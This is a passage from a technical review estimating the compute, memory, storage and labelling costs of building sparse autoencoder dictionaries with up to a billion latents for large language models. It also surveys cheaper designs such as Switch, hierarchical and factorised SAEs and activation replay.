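For the 70-billion-parameter model, the identity gives a dictionary of about 9 million latents if there are 8.5 million features, each takes one latent, and 93% of latents are live. It gives nearly a trillion if there are 21 billion features, each takes 16 latents, and 35% of latents are live. The upper end is unlikely because it requires the model to be full of memorized information and every feature to have eight dimensions. Even without the extremes, the plausible values span several orders of magnitude.

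### Whether there is a fixed number to find

Multiplying features by latents per feature assumes that features can be counted. An example from Templeton and colleagues shows why this is difficult. Their smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco. The middle-sized dictionary had two in its place, and the largest had eleven, each more specific. This is called feature splitting, and earlier work had already found it in much smaller dictionaries.

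The eleven San Francisco latents in the largest dictionary could represent a single feature of the model, or eleven separate features that the smallest dictionary merged. Both descriptions fit the three dictionaries, but they imply different results for larger ones. If there are eleven separate features, the splitting would stop once each had a latent, whereas a single feature with many fine variations could keep splitting as long as the dictionary grew. The number of live latents rose about twelvefold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, so San Francisco's share of them hardly changed, though one example isn't enough to tell whether that is typical.

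Larger dictionaries subdivide what smaller ones contain and also add features that the smaller ones lack. Templeton and colleagues found a group of latents for earthquakes in their two larger dictionaries, with nothing similar nearby in the smallest. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAE stitching to separate the two effects systematically. The paper used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

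In stitching, Leask and colleagues insert a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates something already there, and they call it a reconstruction latent. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by how closely their directions matched those in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2, a latent was usually novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

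Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE did noticeably worse on text where this latent was active. The other 879 latents presumably represented much the same information as the original 768. At this size, most of the extra capacity seems to have gone to new information, but this could change at millions of latents.

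Some of the reconstruction latents each closely matched several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests composition rather than splitting. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, but each description takes two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a single latent describes a blue square. A sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent dictionary, although it contains no new information.

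The number of latents grows quickly when a dictionary assigns them to combinations of features. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, 200 latents would cover the features separately, but covering every combination would take 10,000, or 50 per feature. A dictionary could therefore keep growing long after it had covered every feature the model represents.

To find out how common composition is, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the first SAE's 49,152 directions. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts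 also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about the size of the meta-SAE.

Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large dictionaries are often not atomic and can be broken down further. The evidence for partial decomposition is good, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may include what is specific to each latent. For example, "famous German scientist" describes both Max Planck and Einstein, so a model that can tell them apart needs something more than the shared parts.

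Leask and colleagues test whether SAEs find canonical units, which they define as a set that is unique, complete and atomic. They found that smaller dictionaries were incomplete and that larger ones contained latents that were not atomic. This makes it unlikely that any single dictionary size would give the one correct list of features. It does not prove that no such list exists, and they say they are uncertain whether one does. They studied only two small models and no SAE with millions of latents.

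*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features. Its author took 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic had listed for its dictionary with a million latents and looked for similar ones among those listed for the dictionary with 34 million. Seven had a counterpart. "Villainous plots to take over the world", for example, matched "Expressions of desire to seize power". The other 15, including latents for phishing, spying and betrayal, had none. The author suggests that whether a dictionary contains an important feature might depend on the random starting point of training.

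The tally is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic's lists were not exhaustive. One reader was 80% confident that a search of the whole larger dictionary would find at least some of the missing latents, and the author accepted that the lists might be incomplete. A better test would compare the directions of all the latents in both dictionaries, as stitching does, but only Anthropic could have run it.

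A dictionary can be useful even if it is not unique. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in their smallest dictionary that fires on code for functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function. They then gave Claude 3 Sonnet a program that multiplied 1 by 2 and set this latent to five times its maximum activation. The model output 3 and an explanation that the function returned a sum. The latent influences the model predictably, whether or not a larger dictionary would split it into latents for different kinds of addition.

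For this sort of work, it matters more whether a latent responds to the right things. The LessWrong post argues that Anthropic's latent for errors in code also fires, more weakly, on much that is not an error. An alarm based on it would go off too often, and raising the threshold would make it miss some real errors. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. The smallest of Anthropic's three dictionaries is large enough for identifying texts about San Francisco, but someone who wants separate latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio may need the largest.

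## The compute, memory and labelling bill

Explaining 80% of the variance at one layer of GPT-4 would take roughly a billion latents, according to the fitted curves. The frequency rule gives about the same number for concepts that appear once in a billion tokens. Training a dictionary of that size for one layer would take between 0.7 and 18 times the compute of GPT-4's pretraining. The range reflects uncertainty about how much data so many latents need and how much of the arithmetic the software can skip.

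### Training one dictionary

An SAE with n latents, trained on activation vectors of d numbers, has about 2nd parameters. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Training on each token takes six operations that run through a whole n-by-d table. Two compute the latents' scores and rebuild the activation vector. The other four compute adjustments to the decoder directions, the latent activations, the encoder directions and the offset. Each of the six operations takes nd multiplications and nd additions, so the total is 12nd FLOP per token.

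Only k latents are active on a token, so five of these operations can skip the rest. Gao and colleagues wrote processor routines, called sparse kernels, that do this. With 16 million latents and 128 active, a sparse operation does about 1/125,000 of the work of a dense one. The encoder still has to compute every latent's score to find the k largest, which takes 2·n·d FLOP per token, so sparse kernels reduce the total compute by at most a factor of six. In practice, they found that the encoder accounted for much of the remaining compute.

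A timing from Google's first large suite of SAEs supports the dense formula. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight TPUv3 chips processed a batch for an SAE with 131,072 latents in 45 milliseconds, using 50.8% of the chips' peak speed. For the 3,584-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, the formula's 12nd FLOP per token comes to 23 trillion FLOP for a batch of 4,096 tokens. Completing that in 45 milliseconds would use 52% of the chips' published peak of 123 trillion FLOP per second each, close to the reported 50.8%.

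OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width or its training compute. The calculations below assume that d is 12,288, the width of its predecessor GPT-3, and use an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-4's pretraining took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. For OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens, dense training would have cost

12 × 16 million × 12,288 × 40 billion ≈ 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP

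or about 0.5% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. With ideal sparse kernels it would have cost about 0.08%. All these figures are proportional to d, so they would double if GPT-4 were twice as wide as GPT-3.

### How much data a billion latents need

The compute needed to train a larger dictionary depends on how fast the training data has to grow with it. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens their SAEs needed before the error stopped falling grew approximately as n^0.65 for GPT-4 and n^0.6 for GPT-2 small, where n is the number of latents. Scaling up from 40 billion tokens for 16 million latents, the GPT-4 rule gives about 590 billion tokens for a billion latents. It would take 2.5 trillion tokens if data had to grow in proportion to n, as it would if each rare concept had to appear a fixed number of times.

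| Latents | Training tokens | Dense training, relative to GPT-4's pretraining | With ideal sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 40 billion | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| 1 billion, tokens growing as n^0.65 | 590 billion | 4 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 billion, tokens proportional to n | 2.5 trillion | 18 times | 3 times |
| 1 trillion, tokens growing as n^0.65 | 52 trillion | 390,000 times | 64,000 times |
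| 1 trillion, tokens proportional to n | 2,500 trillion | 18 million times | 3 million times |

Gao and colleagues write that the sublinear rule "must break at some point". A latent learns mainly from the tokens on which it is active, and the number of tokens per latent falls as the dictionary grows. Under the n^0.65 rule, the 2,500 tokens per latent in OpenAI's run would fall to about 590 at a billion latents and 52 at a trillion, and would eventually approach zero, leaving too few examples for each latent to learn a direction.

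They allow that the exponent could stay very slightly below 1 at enormous sizes, because an infinitely wide TopK SAE with their starting weights would need no training. Some latent would already point in almost any direction an activation vector could take. But the effect grows so slowly with n that they don't expect it to matter at realistic scales.

The size at which the rule breaks is unknown, and it may be above or below a billion latents. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would occur 590 times in 590 billion training tokens, which may or may not be enough to learn it. The exact exponent matters less. Gao and colleagues warn that their individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, but changing the exponent by 0.05 changes the compute needed for a billion latents by only about 23%. The starting point could be a larger source of error. OpenAI stopped training its dictionary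 before it converged, so 40 billion tokens was too few by the rule's own standard, and training would probably take more compute than the table shows.

These compute estimates assume training to convergence, and stopping earlier could take far less. Under the compute law for GPT-4, explaining 80% of the variance takes about 0.03% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The joint law, which describes converged dictionaries, requires 800 million latents for the same target at k = 128. Under the n^0.65 rule, training that dictionary would take about three times GPT-4's pretraining compute with dense training, or half of GPT-4's pretraining compute with sparse kernels. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 1,500. Some of the gap may come from different values of k, and some from the conflict between the two fitted floors. Gao and colleagues say they would in practice choose a token budget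 between the two extremes.

Suppose one processor sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour, both round numbers chosen for illustration. The 16-million-latent dictionary would then cost about $130,000 with dense training. A dictionary with a billion latents would cost about $20 million in the cheapest case in the table and $510 million in the most expensive.

### Collecting and storing the activations

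Before training can start, someone has to run the subject model on the SAE's training text to collect its activations. A forward pass through a language model takes about a third of the compute of training on the same token, because training adds a backward pass that takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. If GPT-4 trained on 10 trillion tokens, an assumed figure, running it on 590 billion tokens would take about 2% of its pretraining compute, and running it on 2.5 trillion would take about 8%. Either would add little to the compute needed to train a dictionary of a billion latents. For the 16-million-latent dictionary, collecting activations would have taken about 0.13% of pretraining compute, more than training the SAE itself would take in the ideal sparse case.

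The activation vectors take up far more space than the text. At two bytes per number, one GPT-4 activation vector would take up about 25 kilobytes. Storing one layer's vectors would take about 15 petabytes (15 million gigabytes) for 590 billion tokens and about 61 petabytes for 2.5 trillion. Lieberum and colleagues used four bytes per number and needed about 110 terabytes (100 tebibytes) for 8 billion tokens at a single site in Gemma 2 9B.

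They stored the activations anyway, because they wanted to train many SAEs on the same data and be free to retrain them. By their calculations, keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Reading from disk can then become the bottleneck, because SAEs are shallow and process data very quickly. Training one on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for the disk required more than a gibibyte of data per second, so the team had several training jobs share each stream of data.

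He, Shu and colleagues (2024) instead generated activations during training and discarded them afterwards when they built *Llama Scope*, a suite of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They did this because, by their count, activations need 4,096 times as much storage as the text. This let them train an SAE on a single A100, a common data-centre processor. However, the model has to run again for every additional SAE trained at the same position.

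Stored activations also need shuffling, or the SAE may learn patterns that come only from the order of the data. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) reports that shuffling became an obstacle at 100 terabytes, the size of the dataset for *Towards Monosemanticity*. The team first used many parallel jobs, each of which read the whole dataset and wrote out its own share, but this eventually took days. They then had each job read one slice, shuffle it and split it across 100 files, so that every pass makes the remaining shuffles 100 times smaller. With 100 gigabytes of memory per job, three passes can handle a petabyte and four can handle 100 petabytes. A billion-latent dictionary would therefore need four passes per layer, which is laborious but not a fundamental obstacle.

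### Memory, and the cost of using the dictionary

With a billion latents and d = 12,288, the SAE has about 25 trillion parameters, which take up 49 terabytes at two bytes each. Adam, the standard training algorithm, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, which add 197 terabytes at four bytes per number. The total of 246 terabytes would fill the memory of 3,072 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Gao and colleagues also kept a running average of the weights, which would require storing another copy of them.

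The scores need even more space if the training software holds them all at once. Most of Gao and colleagues' runs used batches of 131,072 tokens, and a billion two-byte scores for each token would take up 262 terabytes. Software can process a batch in smaller pieces, but the team found large batches very important for reducing the overhead of splitting an SAE across processors. They had few other ways to reduce it. Developers often divide a language model by layer, so that different processors work on different layers at the same time, but an SAE has only two layers.

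The dictionary is trained once, but its encoder has to run on every new text to find which latents are active. For a billion latents, that takes 25 trillion FLOP per token. Running GPT-4 itself takes about 0.7 trillion, given the assumption about its training data. Reading a single layer through the dictionary would therefore take about 37 times as much compute as running the model, compared with 0.6 times for the 16-million-latent dictionary. A company could afford to study selected conversations with a billion-latent dictionary, but using one to monitor all of a model's traffic would multiply its computing costs many times over.

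### From one layer to all of them

*Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* (Burget, 2024) makes a rough estimate for Claude 3 Sonnet by assuming that the model has 100 layers and that Anthropic's work on one layer is repeated for each. If GPT-4 also had 100 layers, training a dictionary of a billion latents at each would take about 70 times GPT-4's pretraining compute in the lowest case and 1,800 times in the highest. At the illustrative rental price, that compute would cost between $2 billion and $51 billion.

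Burget also suggests that training SAEs on all layers at once, with 32 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, would naively take 32 times the compute of training the model, or at least 32 times the memory. That is probably too high, partly because, as Burget notes, the factor of 32 applies to the width of the residual stream, not to the model's parameters. If the residual stream has width d, a standard transformer layer has about 12d² parameters and an SAE with 32d latents has 64d², so the SAE would need about five times as much compute per token as the layer. It would also train on far fewer tokens than the model did. But an SAE with a billion latents would be about 81,000 times as wide as GPT-4's assumed residual stream, not 32 times.

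A single run of the subject model produces the activations for every layer, so the model needs to run only once if they can be stored. That run would take 2% or 8% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and the activations for 100 layers would fill between 1.5 and 6 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes). Running the model again for each layer, stopping at that layer, would take about one or four times GPT-4's pretraining compute in total.

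The largest potential saving is to let layers share a dictionary. Each layer preserves most of what is already in the residual stream, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. When McDougall and colleagues tried to build dictionaries spanning several layers by joining SAEs trained on single ones, they kept finding latents at different layers that represented roughly the same concept. They removed these duplicates by starting from the earliest layer and dropping later latents that closely matched any they had already chosen.

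*Group-SAE* (2024) instead trains one SAE for each group of layers. A model with 100 layers in groups of five, for example, would need 20 dictionaries rather than 100. A shared dictionary may fit each layer less well than one trained on that layer alone. Burget expects the results at different layers to look very similar, but with subtle shifts in meaning.

Training across layers also makes scientific sense if, as Templeton and colleagues believe, many features in large models are spread over several layers. An SAE on the residual stream can combine the contributions of earlier layers, because the stream adds them together, but it misses whatever later layers add. A set of separate dictionaries could therefore cost 100 times as much as one and still divide some features incorrectly.

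For dictionaries that span layers, compute is easier to reduce than memory. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent needs a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. McDougall and colleagues note that the number of parameters and the compute for dense training therefore grow with the square of the number of layers, though sparse kernels make the growth in compute roughly linear. With a billion latents spread evenly over 100 layers, the average latent would write to about 50 of them. The transcoder would have more than 600 trillion parameters, about 25 times as many as a single-layer SAE with the same number of latents. Training it with sparse kernels would take a similar amount of compute to training the single-layer SAE, if it needed no more data.

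Google's choices reflect these resource demands. Its 2025 suite has SAEs at every layer of all five Gemma 3 models, but cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the three larger models, the dictionaries that span layers cover only four layers each. Even these took so much compute to train that the team initialized them with the weights of trained single-layer SAEs.

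### Labelling a billion latents

The directions in a trained dictionary are numbered but not labelled, so researchers have to find out what each one responds to, usually with an automated method. For a sample of 768 latents, He and colleagues sent GPT-4o the 20 passages that activated each one most strongly, and the model wrote a description and rated how consistent the pattern was. The SAEs in the whole suite have about 21 million latents.

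Finding the passages becomes harder as latents become rarer. Anthropic searched a dataset of 100 million tokens and kept the strongest activations for each latent, along with a random sample of others. A latent that fires once in a billion tokens would probably not fire at all in that dataset. Collecting 20 examples of it would take about 20 billion tokens, and running a billion-latent encoder over them would use about 2.5% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

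If each passage is 100 tokens long, 20 passages come to 2,000 tokens per latent, or 2 trillion tokens for the whole dictionary. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, each label would cost a fifth of a cent and a billion labels would cost $2 million. The total would be $200,000 at $0.10 per million tokens and $20 million at $10.

Checking the labels costs more than writing them. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" covers every case in which the latent fires, so it can score well on a test made up mostly of those cases, even though it is wrong about most uses of the word. They expect this problem to become more serious as larger dictionaries produce sparser and more specific latents. Catching it requires text on which the latent should not fire, and they found this extremely expensive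 when they used GPT-4 to predict the activations. Using another 100 passages to check each latent would add 10,000 tokens per latent, or $10 million in total at the same price.

People could review only a small fraction of the labels. At ten seconds each, a billion labels would take 2.8 million hours, or about 1,400 years of full-time work. He et al. examined some of their latents by hand and found that about 10% were not interpretable. At that rate, a billion latents would include about 100 million with no usable label.

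Even with checking, labelling would cost less than the $20 million assigned to the cheapest training run, so it is not the main obstacle at these prices. Much of it may also be unnecessary. Templeton and colleagues point out that once a dictionary exists, finding the latents relevant to a particular question typically takes only one or a few well-chosen prompts. With 128 active latents per token, a 1,000-token conversation can involve at most 128,000 different latents, and describing them all would cost about $260. Labelling on demand would not help someone search the whole dictionary for concepts they had not thought to test, which is one of the main reasons to build a complete dictionary.

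### What open suites have cost

Public projects have used their compute to train many small dictionaries. Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity levels, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues report that they used over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that the project used about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute another model used to generate Gemma's training targets.

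These two percentages are consistent. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so Gemma Scope took a little over 6 × 10^22. That is about four times the compute that OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents would need with ideal sparse computation, but Gemma Scope trained more than 30 million latents across two complete models and part of a third. A billion latents at one layer of GPT-4 would need at least 230 times as much compute as all of Gemma Scope.

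According to Google DeepMind (2025), the larger Gemma Scope 2 suite involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for its predecessor. Most of the extra effort went into covering more models, layers and types of dictionary, since the widest SAEs in both suites have about a million latents. A single dictionary with a billion latents for GPT-4 would have about 25 trillion parameters.

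Llama Scope (He et al.) covered Llama 3.1 8B in a similar way, with SAEs of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents at four positions in each of its 32 layers. The Qwen-Scope suite of 2026 stays within the same range of sizes. So researchers can afford to cover every layer of a small model, and companies can afford to train tens of millions of latents at one layer of a large one. Nobody has published an attempt to train that many latents at every layer of a large model.

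### Whether full coverage would cost more than training the model

Templeton and colleagues claimed that full coverage would take more compute than training the model itself. The cost model can estimate how large the dictionaries would have to be for that to be true. With GPT-4's assumed width and 100 layers, training a separate dictionary for each layer would match its pretraining compute at about 23 to 25 million latents per layer with dense training, and 57 to 75 million with ideal sparse kernels.

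The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million live latents. If a complete dictionary needed only ten times as many, or 120 million per layer, training one for every layer would take at least twice the model's pretraining compute. If it needed 100 times as many, each dictionary would have more than a billion live latents, and training them all would take more than 70 times the pretraining compute. These figures use GPT-4's estimated compute in place of Sonnet's, which Anthropic has not disclosed.

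Gemma 2 9B provides a check with fewer unknowns. Training one dictionary of 131,072 latents on 8 billion tokens at each of its 42 layers takes about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP by the dense formula, or roughly 0.5% of the model's own training compute. Dictionaries 100 times wider, with 13 million latents each, would take about 9 times the model's training compute if data grew as n^0.65, and 45 times if it grew in proportion to n. With ideal sparse kernels, the range would be 1.5 to 7.5 times. Training a dictionary of this width, which is comparable to those of 2024, at every layer would therefore take more compute than training the model itself.

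The claim therefore holds for separate dictionaries for each layer, built with 2024 methods, provided that Anthropic was right about how many features were missing. It is much less certain if layers can share a dictionary, though nobody has shown that a single one would be enough. One billion-latent dictionary shared by every layer of GPT-4 could take as little as 0.7 times the model's pretraining compute, assuming ideal sparse kernels and the more favourable data rule.

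The comparison also changes as models grow, because the compute needed to train an SAE depends on the model's width and not directly on its pretraining compute. Suppose a later model took 100 times GPT-4's pretraining compute and was twice as wide, with the same 100 layers. If a billion latents per layer were still enough, the lowest estimate for training the SAEs would fall from about 70 times the model's pretraining compute to 1.4 times. If the larger model needed ten billion latents per layer, the estimate would be about 64 times.

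## Cheaper ways to build very large dictionaries

With sparse kernels, nearly all the compute for training a billion-latent dictionary goes into scoring every latent on every token. Encoders that skip most of these scores therefore save the most compute. Other methods reduce the number of activation vectors to collect and store, or improve the results from a given number of latents.

### Sending each token to a small dictionary

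*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Switch SAE, which splits one large SAE into many small ones, called experts, to reach the widths that frontier models might require. A router computes a probability for each expert from the activation vector, and only the most probable expert processes the vector, as an ordinary TopK SAE. The Switch SAE multiplies that expert's output by the expert's probability, which allows training to adjust the router.

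The router might send nearly all tokens to a few experts, so a second loss term discourages this. For each expert, the share of tokens it receives is multiplied by the average probability the router assigns to it. The loss term is the sum of these products times the number of experts. With two experts, it equals 2 if every token goes to the same one with full confidence, and 1 if the tokens are split evenly.

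With M latents divided among N experts, each token requires N + M/N scores instead of M. For a billion latents and 64 experts, that is about 16 million scores. One large batch of scores would take up about 4 terabytes instead of 262. Running the finished encoder on new text would take a little over half as much compute as running GPT-4, compared with 37 times as much for an undivided dictionary. The dictionary's parameters still take up just as much memory, although each processor can hold a different expert.

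Mudide and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, mostly at one layer and with about 820 million training tokens. With 32 active latents per token, Switch SAEs could often match the reconstruction error of ordinary TopK SAEs using about a tenth of the training compute. The main comparisons used up to eight experts with 24,576 latents each, or about 197,000 in total.

The saving is smaller than the number of experts because a Switch SAE needs more latents to reach the same error. Only one expert runs on each token, so a feature that occurs in tokens sent to different experts needs a latent in each of them. Between 5% and 10% of the Switch SAEs' latents had a near-duplicate (a cosine similarity above 0.9), while the ordinary SAEs had essentially none. Duplication could be worse for rare concepts than these percentages suggest. If a concept appears 590 times in the training data and the router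 spreads those tokens evenly over ten experts, each expert sees only 59 examples of it.

Routing also worked less well outside the residual stream. On the MLP outputs of GPT-2's second layer, a Switch SAE recovered 70.1% of the loss, compared with 88.8% for an ordinary SAE of the same width. On the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the gap was much smaller, at 98.9% compared with 99.1%.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, tried to reduce the duplication by running several experts on each token and choosing the most active latents across all of them. They also amplified the differences between each expert's encoder directions. They report 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less redundancy than earlier routed SAEs. Most of the benefit of running several experts came from adding the second expert.

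Their results also cast some doubt on the tenfold saving. With the same compute per token, their Switch SAE did no better than an ordinary TopK SAE, although it had 32 times as many latents. But the ordinary SAE had only 768 latents, as many as the activation vector has dimensions, as did each Switch expert. The experts in the earlier study were 32 times larger, so the two results may not conflict. Both studies used dictionaries with far fewer than a million latents.

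### Hierarchical and factorised encoders

A router's groups may not mean anything to a person. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson et al., 2025) instead attaches a small dictionary to each latent of an ordinary SAE. In one example, a parent latent for marriage has sub-latents for divorce and engagement. The sub-latents run only when their parent is active, and at most one sub-latent per parent can be active at a time. They also work in a space of only four or eight dimensions, so they add little to the computation needed to score the parents.

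On Gemma 2 2B, Muchane and colleagues report that an SAE with 64 sub-latents per parent matched the reconstruction of a standard SAE at a quarter of the compute, though they did not analyse compute in detail. The comparison also favours their design somewhat, because 32 active parents can add another 32 active sub-latents. But the hierarchical SAEs also had less absorption, and their latents were more consistent between translations of the same sentence.

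This design would save memory as well as compute. A billion sub-latents would need about 16 million parents with 64 sub-latents each. Each parent with its sub-latents would have about 18d parameters, where d is the width of the residual stream, compared with 128d for 64 ordinary latents. The whole dictionary would therefore be about seven times smaller. However, every rare concept would have to fit under a more general parent, in a space of eight dimensions, and couldn't be active at the same time as the parent's other sub-latents. *Digging Deeper* (2026) uses a similar two-level encoder that allows several sub-latents under one parent.

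Another way to reduce the computation needed for scoring is to build each latent's score from two shared parts. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) divides the encoder into groups called heads, each with two short lists of intermediate scores. Every pair with one score from each list defines a latent. If both scores are positive, the latent's score is the square root of their product, so 4 and 9 give 6. Otherwise it is zero. Two lists of four scores define 16 latents, so the encoder computes 8 scores from the full activation vector instead of 16.

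In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, with up to 65,536 latents, this method reduced encoder compute by more than 40% and lowered explained variance by less than one percentage point. Inside a Switch SAE, it matched or improved on the ordinary encoder in most configurations. The decoder still stores a full direction for every latent, so memory falls by less than half.

A factorised encoder suits features that combine, such as colours and shapes. With 100 colour scores and 100 shape scores, it could cover all 10,000 combinations. But this structure does not help with latents that share no parts with others. The intermediate scores are also less interpretable than the latents, and some respond to several distinct things.

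### Reusing stored activations

None of these encoders reduces the number of activation vectors that have to be collected. Koriagin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a smaller collection would be enough if the SAE trained on it repeatedly. They fixed the total number of training tokens at 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion and varied how many were unique. For each total, the smallest collection had 1/128 as many activations as training tokens, so the SAE passed over it 128 times.

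Explained variance rose quickly as the collection of unique activations grew, then levelled off. At the largest training budget, a dictionary of 16,000 latents came within half a percentage point of its best result with 20 million activations, and one of 128,000 latents did so with 160 million. This reduced storage 64-fold and eightfold, respectively, and the reductions for all other combinations of budget and width fell within that range.

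The fitted law for their main experiments, on the middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, is

explained variance = 0.760 − 0.328 · D^(−0.486) − 0.440 · E^(−0.477)

where D is the number of latents and E is an effective number of training tokens that discounts repeats. The constants match the reported results if D is in thousands and E in millions. The effective number is

E = U · [1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

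where U is the number of unique activations, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* measures how many of those passes are useful before the benefit fades. R* itself falls as the dictionary grows, as 103.3 · D^(−0.526). It is about 24 for 16,000 latents and 8 for 128,000. For the larger dictionary, eight passes over 160 million activations are worth about 910 million fresh ones, although the SAE trains on 1.28 billion tokens in all. The difference costs only about 0.3 percentage points of explained variance.

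The levelling-off also appeared at two other layers, in three Qwen3 models, under other sparsity rules, and on mathematical text and Python code. The exact savings depend on the tolerance; halving it to a quarter of a percentage point doubled the number of activations needed for Python.

An eightfold saving is unlikely to carry over to a billion latents. If R* kept falling at the fitted rate, it would be about 0.07, and all the extra passes together would be worth only 7% as much as the first. At the largest budget, the number of unique activations needed also grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size, at about 1,250 per latent. At that rate, a billion latents would need 1.25 trillion unique activations, more than the 590 billion training tokens in the lower estimate for GPT-4. Both calculations extend the results to a dictionary almost 8,000 times larger than any in the study.

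Replay also can't help an SAE learn a rare concept if the collected activations contain no example of it, however many passes are made. If a concept occurs with probability p at each token, and the tokens are independent, a collection of U activations misses it entirely with probability (1 − p)^U. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a collection of a billion activations has about a 37% chance of missing it. Real tokens are correlated, so the formula is only a guide.

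Even when the stored data includes a rare concept, replay reduces the variety of examples. If an eighth of 590 billion activations were stored, the SAE would still see a once-in-a-billion concept about 590 times in training, but in only about 74 different contexts. This would barely change the average error. According to the fitted law, 12 billion effective tokens would bring a dictionary of any size within half a percentage point of the best it could reach with unlimited data. For a billion latents, that is 12 tokens per latent, too few for the SAE to learn a separate latent for every rare concept.

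A direct comparison of latents supports this caution. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* matched the latents of SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data one to one with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, the share with a close match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, so the extra data clearly changed what the SAE learned, even though reconstruction was already near its best with either amount. A perfect match is not a realistic standard, because SAEs trained from different random starting points also learn substantially different latents.

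In the study, choosing activations that were as far apart as possible, instead of sampling them at random, usually improved automated interpretability scores but made reconstruction worse.

### Better use of the same latents

Latents that die during training waste compute and memory. A training recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025 is designed to prevent these deaths. It sets each latent's starting offset so that about 10,000 latents fire on every token, however large the dictionary is. A small penalty on latents that fail to fire can then help them recover. The recipe also gives every latent its own firing threshold and replaces the L1 penalty with one that levels off for large activations.

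Anthropic found the penalty on silent latents extremely helpful, but did not test every choice separately or publish a figure for the compute saved. The penalty may also make sparse kernels less effective, because it changes the encoder directions of inactive latents, which those kernels would otherwise skip.

A training method that works at one dictionary size can fail at another. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that its method at the time left less than 1% of latents dead and worked without issues up to several million latents. Yet most latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, published later that year, were dead.

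Adjusting an SAE at the end of training can also save compute. Training it throughout on the subject model's predictions as well as on reconstruction takes a lot of compute, because the model has to run forwards and backwards for every batch. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, did this only for the last 25 million tokens, using SAEs with up to about 65,000 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The short adjustment reduced added loss by 20% to 50% and usually matched or beat full training on predictions, but it did worse with only 20 active latents per token.

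Under the invented inputs used earlier to convert added loss into a compute-equivalent, the same reduction would raise the score of OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary from 10% to between 15% and 29%. With those inputs, a billion-latent dictionary would score 14% to 18% without fine-tuning. A brief period of fine-tuning might therefore preserve predictions better than making the dictionary 60 times larger.

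The fine-tuning would do little for concept coverage, because a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would probably not occur at all in 25 million. Karvonen also found that very simple corrections gave much of the same improvement, which suggests that the fine-tuning mainly removes a shared error rather than teaching the SAE new features. Scores on other interpretability tests were mixed.

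A suite of SAEs also takes more compute if every sparsity level needs its own training run. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) instead trains one SAE for several levels by averaging the reconstruction losses at different numbers of active latents, all computed in a single forward pass. This could save several runs when researchers want to compare sparsity levels, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed for a single run.

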